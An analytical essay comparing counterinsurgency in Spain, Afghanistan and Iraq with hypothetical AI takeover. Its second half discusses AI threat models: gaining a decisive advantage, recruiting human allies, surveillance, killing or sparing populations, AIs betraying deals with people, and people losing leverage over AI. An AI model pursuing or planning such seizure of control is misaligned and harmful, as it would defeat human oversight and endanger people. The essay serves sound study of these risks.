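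In April 2021 President Joe Biden confirmed that all American troops would leave. The contractors who maintained the Afghan air force left too, so isolated garrisons could no longer count on supplies or air support. The Taliban sent elders to offer soldiers safe passage if they gave up their posts, and many accepted. Some had gone months without pay, and few wanted to die for a government that seemed doomed. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August. Nine days later President Ashraf Ghani fled and the Taliban entered Kabul.

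The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, but many of them did not exist. The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction later judged that the decision to withdraw was the most important single cause of the collapse. That decision explains the timing of the collapse better than the weakness of the state. After nearly twenty years, the state still depended on foreign aircraft, money and repairs, and many of its soldiers did not expect it to survive without them.

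Al-Qaeda also outlasted the occupation, though much reduced. In July 2022 an American drone killed its leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in central Kabul.

### Winning consent or using force

In *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy*, Hazelton argues that governments defeat insurgencies by making deals with rival elites and using force. In this account, the elites, such as warlords, communal leaders and defectors, supply fighters and information. The government uses force to control civilians and cut off the insurgents' food, money and recruits, and it attacks the insurgents until they can no longer fight. Hazelton considers reforms for everyone unnecessary, whereas much Western thinking about counterinsurgency holds that bad government causes rebellion and better government ends it. On that view, fairer politics, less corruption and care to avoid harming civilians should win people over, and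 they will then inform on the insurgents.

Hazelton's main evidence comes from campaigns that supporters of reform usually cite as models. In Malaya the British moved about half a million people into guarded settlements, deported more than 30,000 and held 34,000 without trial for over 28 days, according to the Belfer Center's *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies*, a summary of her research. In Dhofar, a region of Oman, British-led forces bombed inhabited areas, and successive sultans refused to share power. In El Salvador the government killed priests and destroyed villages, and most reforms came after the peace agreement. She finds no growth in popular support for any of the three governments before the fighting ended. She calls successful counterinsurgency an ugly business and does not recommend such methods.

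Fitzsimmons (2018), in *Response to Article Review 87*, disputes much of the Malayan evidence. He argues that the British did carry out reforms and that Hazelton's description of the new villages as prison camps is questionable. He also argues that Malaya had so many advantages that nobody can say which one decided the war. The insurgents had no foreign support, the Korean War had sharply raised the prices of tin and rubber, and Britain had committed itself to independence. He adds that few supporters of reform ever thought it had to benefit everyone or work without force, so Hazelton holds them to an unfairly high standard.

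His best example of successful reform comes from South Vietnam. In 1970 the government gave tenant farmers the land they worked and compensated the owners, without asking which side the tenants had supported. A former Communist official told the researcher Jeffrey Race that rebuilt local government, larger village militias and talk of land reform had made it much harder for the Communists to get food, information and recruits in the villages. The Vietcong had also lost a great many men in the Tet Offensive of 1968. The insurgency faded, but North Vietnam's regular army conquered the South in 1975.

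Fitzsimmons also uses Race's work to explain why aid often fails. Villagers in Long An province gladly accepted clinics, roads and loans from the government but kept helping the revolution, because the aid would not change who was at the bottom. Similarly, the Ishaqzai in Sangin needed protection from the men who governed them far more than they needed a new clinic.

There is some evidence from Iraq that providing services reduced violence. The economist Eli Berman and the political scientists Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter found that small reconstruction projects reduced attacks, mainly after the summer of 2007, by which time troops were living close enough to protect the projects and the people who used them. But Biddle and colleagues find no sign that better services caused the turnaround of 2007 by winning uncommitted Iraqis over to Maliki's government.

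The Awakening fits Hazelton's theory fairly well. The Americans paid tribal leaders, including some responsible for killings, and attacked those who held out, while Iraq's government conceded very little. But deals with elites do not always help. The Anbar sheikhs got insurgents to change sides with them, whereas Karzai's warlord governors mostly made new enemies for the government. Suchet also fits the theory, since he ruled Aragon through respectable Spanish officials and used executions, but French troops elsewhere in Spain burned villages for years without subduing them.

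Hazelton studied only campaigns that the government's side won, so her cases cannot show when force fails. To count as a success, a campaign also had to be followed by five years without serious renewed violence, which is a short test of whether an insurgency can return. She mentions Turkey's war with the PKK from 1984 to 1999 as a success without reform, but the war resumed in 2004. Iraq's calm also lasted about five years, from mid-2008 until violence rose again in 2013.

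Both sides of this debate can therefore point to insurgencies that shrank, but they have much less evidence about what stops one from returning. In Iraq, deals and force were enough to reduce violence within a year. The failure to give Sunnis a secure place in the state afterwards made it easier for the Islamic State to return, so reform may matter more for keeping peace than for achieving it. Malaya is consistent with this, since it became independent in 1957 under an elected government in which most of its main communities had a share.

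## What the record says about AI takeover and human resistance

The occupiers in these wars had limited troops, depended on local people and could go home. Some researchers think AI systems may one day fight humans without those limits. An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Ryan Greenblatt uses a stricter definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*: the AIs must hold effectively all power, must not be controlled by any human group, and must not have gained that power through deals with people that the AIs largely kept.

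A decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. This takes more than the ability to win battles. The United States took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, but two years later the road from the city to its airport was still among the most dangerous in Iraq.

A takeover might also happen without a war. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) surveys several meanings of "loss of control", including a gradual process in which people hand over one task after another until they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The three wars provide very little evidence about that route, because it might involve no invasion for people to resist.

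### Three things an AI might want

An AI that defeated human armies might still need people to run mines, farms and power stations. It might instead have no use for their work and try only to stop them from organising against it. Or it might set out to kill everyone. Resistance would have to achieve something different in each case.

| Aim | What would count as failure | Evidence from the three wars |
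|---|---|---|
| Rule people whose work it needs | Work, taxes or supplies stop arriving | Direct |
| Prevent organised opposition | People build a force that can threaten it | Indirect |
| Kill everyone | Enough people survive to recover | None |

The wars are direct evidence only about takeovers in which the ruler needs people's work, because the occupiers needed it too. Napoleon wanted Spanish taxes and food, and a working kingdom for his brother. The Americans wanted governments in Kabul and Baghdad that could police their countries without foreign help. Both needed many people to cooperate, so insurgents could do serious harm just by making cooperation dangerous.

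An AI that only wanted to prevent organised opposition could let the police disappear and the roads close. The Afghan National Resistance Front has survived for five years without seriously threatening the Taliban, and such an AI might count a similar result as a complete success. The return of the Taliban and of the Islamic State shows that scattered groups can become dangerous again, but both could recover in territory across a border. None of the three occupiers tried to kill a whole population, so their failures are no evidence of how hard that would be.

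### How one-sided would the fight be?

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, expect no prolonged contest between people and a superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink humanity as a whole. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They argue that a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies in areas of science that nobody yet understands. The book's description compares the conflict to a chess program beating the best human players. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes another of their comparisons, "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military".

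The cavalry comparison fits the opening weeks in Afghanistan and Iraq fairly well, when American aircraft destroyed units that could barely shoot back. The insurgencies began after the losers stopped fighting as an army and went home, which a cavalry regiment from 1825 could also do. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a superintelligence to want the cavalrymen's farms or labour, so it would never have to govern them. The three wars are evidence against their view only if the AI needs people for some time or cannot kill them quickly.

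Another reason the wars cannot settle whether people could resist an AI takeover is that no war in the record pitted people against a far more intelligent opponent. Spanish, Afghan and Iraqi insurgents were as intelligent as the people occupying their countries and learned from their mistakes about as fast.

Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. He points out that better security or closer monitoring might have stopped the AI at many points in the book's takeover story. Even a brilliant designer may need slow experiments to develop a new technology. By then there could also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might defend people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side either, and that the AIs could cooperate with each other. Much of the disagreement is about how much thinking faster speeds up work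 in the physical world. Kraus accepts that the gains could be very large but thinks they might still not be enough.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs would not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, and he estimates that the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers and run more copies on them.

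Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", which covers all three aims in the table. The number of AIs he describes matters least for enslaving people. The American command in Afghanistan had plenty of analysts and planners but lacked people who could stay in a village overnight and protect an informer. Several hundred million AIs working remotely would not fill that gap without robots or human helpers, though Karnofsky expects them to have both. He accepts that people could try to switch off the servers, but he doubts that this would save them.

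Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, comes closer to conceding a long struggle. He led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs that have won the trust of a company and the US government kill most people quickly. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, accepted most of the story for the sake of argument but doubted the ending, because he thought people could develop good defences by then. Kokotajlo replied that history is usually messy and that he could imagine "something more like a messy war". He still thought the outlook would be grim by that point, because the AIs would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

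Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, added that Buterin's defences would have to come from AIs. If the best AIs were all on the same side, they could build the defences badly or not at all. The three wars differed in this respect. Iraqi insurgents, for example, took their shells from unguarded depots and did not need the Americans to make them.

### Extinction and the survivors

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND studied only whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Vermeer explains in his 2025 Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They concluded that extinction would be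 immensely hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out.

A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, people it could persuade to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without humans. His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They also thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

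Critics of this work reply that a conqueror seldom has to kill everyone to take control. In May 1940 German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered soon afterwards. An AI that gained control this way would have no reason to hurry in deciding what to do with its subjects.

The Dutch case supports the critics more than its death toll suggests. Dutch people went on strike, hid fugitives and printed illegal newspapers, but Allied armies had to drive the Germans out five years after the surrender. The Germans had kept the Dutch civil service and police at work, which the coalition failed to do in Iraq. This control made mass killing much easier, and with the help of those officials and their population records, the Germans deported and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. On the other hand, the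 bombing alone did not bring about the surrender, because Germany had first beaten the Dutch army in several days of fighting. Spain also shows that surrenders do not always last.

Some writers think it hardly matters whether a few people survive. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page on the educational site AISafety.info, accepts that an AI might ignore remote communities because they would pose no threat unless they started to rebuild civilisation. But it argues that they would die anyway as AI-run industry grew, took over the land and heated the planet. The example of the National Resistance Front gives some support to the first claim, since surviving is much easier than becoming strong enough to matter. Whether the survivors would later die depends on what the AI wants and how fast it could build, and insurgencies provide no evidence about either.

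If an AI takeover happens, Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die on average and that extinction is about 25 per cent likely.

| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants people dead | 8% | 4% |
| The struggle to take or keep power | No figure; about 25% of people on average | 5% |

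The figures for the struggle assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Greenblatt calls his notes speculative, and small changes in the assumptions make a big difference. He thinks AIs would more likely than not care at least slightly about keeping people alive, and that keeping them alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. One reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

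Greenblatt also expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because it would find it harder to win otherwise. This suggests that resistance strong enough to threaten an AI, but not to beat it, might give the AI a reason to kill more people. But a weaker AI might also need human allies for a while, which would be a reason to spare some people.

### Do rulers still need consent?

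In 2026 an internet forum post, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, set off a debate about the same question for human governments. It starts from a common explanation for the rise of democracy, which is that rulers needed ordinary people's support once armies depended on masses of men with guns. The post suggests that this dependence may be ending. Robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, surveillance might make dissenters easier to find, and a government that controlled automated industry would have less need to tax workers. Rulers might then find it easy to ignore mass protests.

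The main critic in the replies argued that the hard part of an occupation is persuading people to accept the government. Without that acceptance, he said, a ruler cannot draw much power from a modern economy, and no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or displace everyone nearby. A defender of the post replied that if robots can guard the mine, work it and build more robots, their owner does not need anyone's approval. Another participant thought the two sides agreed about how the situation would work and disagreed mainly about how willing the ruler would be to kill.

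A hostile population can deny an occupier some resources, but not necessarily all of them. The French in Spain struggled to collect food and taxes from a hostile countryside. But Iraq still produced about 2 million barrels of oil a day in 2005 and 2006, at the height of the insurgency, down from 2.5 million before the war. Saboteurs kept the northern export pipeline closed for much of that time, while most of the southern fields kept working. However, the oil workers in the south were Iraqis, and few of their neighbours were fighting the coalition. Nobody has tested whether robots could run an oilfield among people who wanted to stop them.

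Much of the forum's evidence about current wars is weak. The post cites Ukraine to show what happens when riflemen face drones. But both armies there have drones and still send infantry to hold ground, so we can learn little from the front line about controlling an occupied town. Other participants pointed out that occupation may no longer be necessary, because a state that only wants to destroy an enemy's factories and air defences can do that from a distance. One noted that cheap drones might favour a young engineer with modest means as easily as the owner of a very large AI model.

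The historical premise is also doubtful. One participant observed that pikes, longbows and guns had broken the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before most of Europe had anything like democracy. Even if the premise is wrong, a government with loyal machines would not have to worry that its soldiers might go home, as Saddam Hussein's did.

### Soldiers from a factory

Occupiers have usually been short of troops. At 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, controlling today's 8.3 billion people would take about 166 million. Karnofsky's several hundred million AI copies would exceed that number if each had a body. But the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, most of them fixed in place. An AI occupier would therefore face a severe shortage of robots at first, though the shortage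 could disappear later. Robots would not need tours of duty, but they would need power, spare parts and repairs.

An AI might also find people to fight for it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AI systems announce that they are the new government. More than a few per cent of people, but fewer than half, accept them, partly because they would rather join a rising power than oppose it. With the AIs' help, they win a world war against everyone else. The story is only an illustration, but its most familiar step, recruiting allies, has precedents in these wars. Afghans did most of the ground fighting that brought down the Taliban, and former insurgents did much to turn the war in Anbar. Such allies also bring their own enemies, as Karzai's governors did.

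Staff shortages and bad decisions both contributed to the collapse of government and the scattering of soldiers. An AI could avoid both outcomes by keeping officials in their jobs and paying them. It could supply administrators in any language within hours. It could also keep in office a leader whom people would obey if told to surrender, as the Allies did with Hirohito. None of this requires superhuman intelligence, and human occupiers have managed it before. But it would work only if the takeover left a government intact and its officials were willing to serve.

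### What surveillance can find

The identification problem seems to be the limit that AI could change most, because cameras and phone records can help identify insurgents even when witnesses are too frightened to talk. An AI could also read everything it collected, which no human intelligence service has had the staff to do. In 2009 Lyall and Wilson doubted that any technology could replace the local knowledge soldiers gain on foot patrols, but much of that knowledge now exists in messages, payments and location records.

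Accuracy would still be a serious problem, because insurgents are rare. Iraq in July 2004 had an estimated one insurgent for every 1,250 people. At that ratio, a system that recognised 99 per cent of insurgents and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag nearly 13 innocent people for each insurgent. It would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 11,000 for nine in ten of the people it flagged to be insurgents. Watching people for longer could reduce the errors, unless the same innocent habits kept looking suspicious.

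The harm a ruler suffers from mistaken arrests also depends on its aims. An AI that needed people to work would lose labour by arresting thirteen innocent workers for each fighter, and might drive some of their relatives to resist. An AI that wanted only to prevent organised opposition might accept those errors, and one that meant to kill everyone would not need to identify insurgents.

Gaza is the clearest recent case of heavy surveillance failing to end an armed movement. Israel controlled the airspace and most of the borders of a territory with about two million people, kept drones overhead and used software to help choose targets. In January 2025, after 15 months of war, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. When a ceasefire began that October, Hamas gunmen were back on the streets within days. But Hamas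 had spent years digging tunnels, and Israeli troops did not stay in most neighbourhoods after clearing them, so Israel never combined its surveillance with lasting control on the ground.

The evidence from Xinjiang, in western China, points the other way. Xinjiang has about 25 million people, roughly as many as Iraq had in 2003. From 2017 the Chinese authorities combined cameras, phone searches and a large police database with the detention of perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Attacks had killed many people there earlier in the decade, but outsiders have learned of no major attack since. However, the state in Xinjiang had never collapsed, it had hired tens of thousands of extra police, and it kept out most independent reporters. The two cases suggest that surveillance works best when added to dense physical control. An AI with few robots or human police might therefore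 know a great deal but be unable to act on it everywhere.

Ties among relatives, neighbours and old comrades did not depend on any weakness of the occupier and would also exist under an AI. Surveillance could make those ties risky to use, since a visit to a former commander would leave a trace, but people who met in person without carrying devices would leave fewer traces. Insurgents might also use AI themselves. INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, recommends a permanent intelligence centre to track adversaries' use of AI in irregular warfare. This recommendation shows what military planners expect, but it isn't evidence of how well such methods work.

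### When nobody needs human work

The ruler's need for labour matters more than any other limit, because it determines whether people can hurt the ruler by refusing to cooperate. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. In this model, mutual advantage can protect people only while the AI's dependence on them and what it would lose in a conflict together exceed the share of resources that people need.

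Suppose, with invented numbers, that people need 10 units, an AI gains 8 from their work, and it would lose 5 by fighting them. Fighting would lose the AI 13 units to gain 10, so it does better by leaving people their share. If machines take over the work, the AI would lose only 5 by fighting, and peace is no longer the better choice. Insurgents in the three wars had two kinds of leverage. They increased the occupier's losses from fighting, and they disrupted work and taxes that the occupier wanted. Against an AI that did not need people's work, insurgents would have only the first kind.

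The paper compares this with *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do a job it had needed them for. It also considers ways to preserve human leverage, such as keeping control of the chips that AI runs on. Laws could also protect people, but only if they still bound the AI after people lost that leverage. The same reasoning applies if some people control the AI, because everyone else would then depend on how much those people cared about them.

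People can also come to depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if AI runs finance, medicine or power supplies, switching it off may do so much damage that nobody dares, even where people have the legal right and physical access. A Spanish farmer could live without the French, and most Afghan villages had never received much from Kabul. People in a modern city that relied on AI for food and electricity would hurt themselves by sabotaging those systems. The nearest parallel in the three wars is the Afghan army of 2021, which lost much of its air support when the American contractors left.

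The paper's remedies are independent backup systems, people who keep the skills to run things, and practice in switching over. Little such planning exists. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, finds very little work on what to do after an AI begins operating outside human control, compared with the extensive research on preventing it.

### Restraint, refuge and the choice to leave

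French reprisals in Spain never subdued Navarre, which is a good reason to doubt the common view that insurgencies survive because occupiers are restrained. But the French needed Spaniards to grow food and pay taxes, which limited how many they could kill or drive away. An AI with no such need could go much further, and evidence from Chechnya suggests extreme force can sometimes suppress resistance, at least locally. Human soldiers can also refuse orders, desert or change sides, which limits what an occupier can do, whereas AI-controlled weapons might never do so. An AI's values might also restrain it, and this is the point on which Greenblatt disagrees most with Yudkowsky and Soares.

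If an AI controlled the whole world, resistance fighters would have no foreign refuge like the ones the Taliban had in Quetta and Wellington's army had in Portugal. In RAND's data, insurgents without outside support seldom won, but they were all fighting human governments, so their record doesn't predict how resistance to an AI would fare. Until a takeover was complete, countries outside the AI's control could still shelter and arm resistance fighters, much as Pakistan did for the Taliban.

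A rival AI might also act as a patron. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's scenario, one participant suggested that an AI competing with two others might offer people a deal in return for the use of their resources. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could not enforce such a deal and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Pakistani help kept the Taliban insurgency supplied for years, although the two sides never fully trusted each other. But the Taliban remained useful to Pakistan. People whose usefulness was shrinking would have much less time to benefit from an AI's help.

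Every occupier in these wars had a home elsewhere. Napoleon moved troops from Spain to Russia, and Americans could lose in Afghanistan without endangering their own country. Insurgents only had to last until staying no longer seemed worthwhile to the occupier; they did not have to destroy its army. An AI whose computers and factories were spread across the world could not withdraw like this, and people who threatened that equipment would threaten its survival. It might still leave some areas alone because they had nothing of use to it. People there could survive for a long time, but they could not count on the occupier's departure to bring down the government they were fighting, as the Taliban could in 2021.
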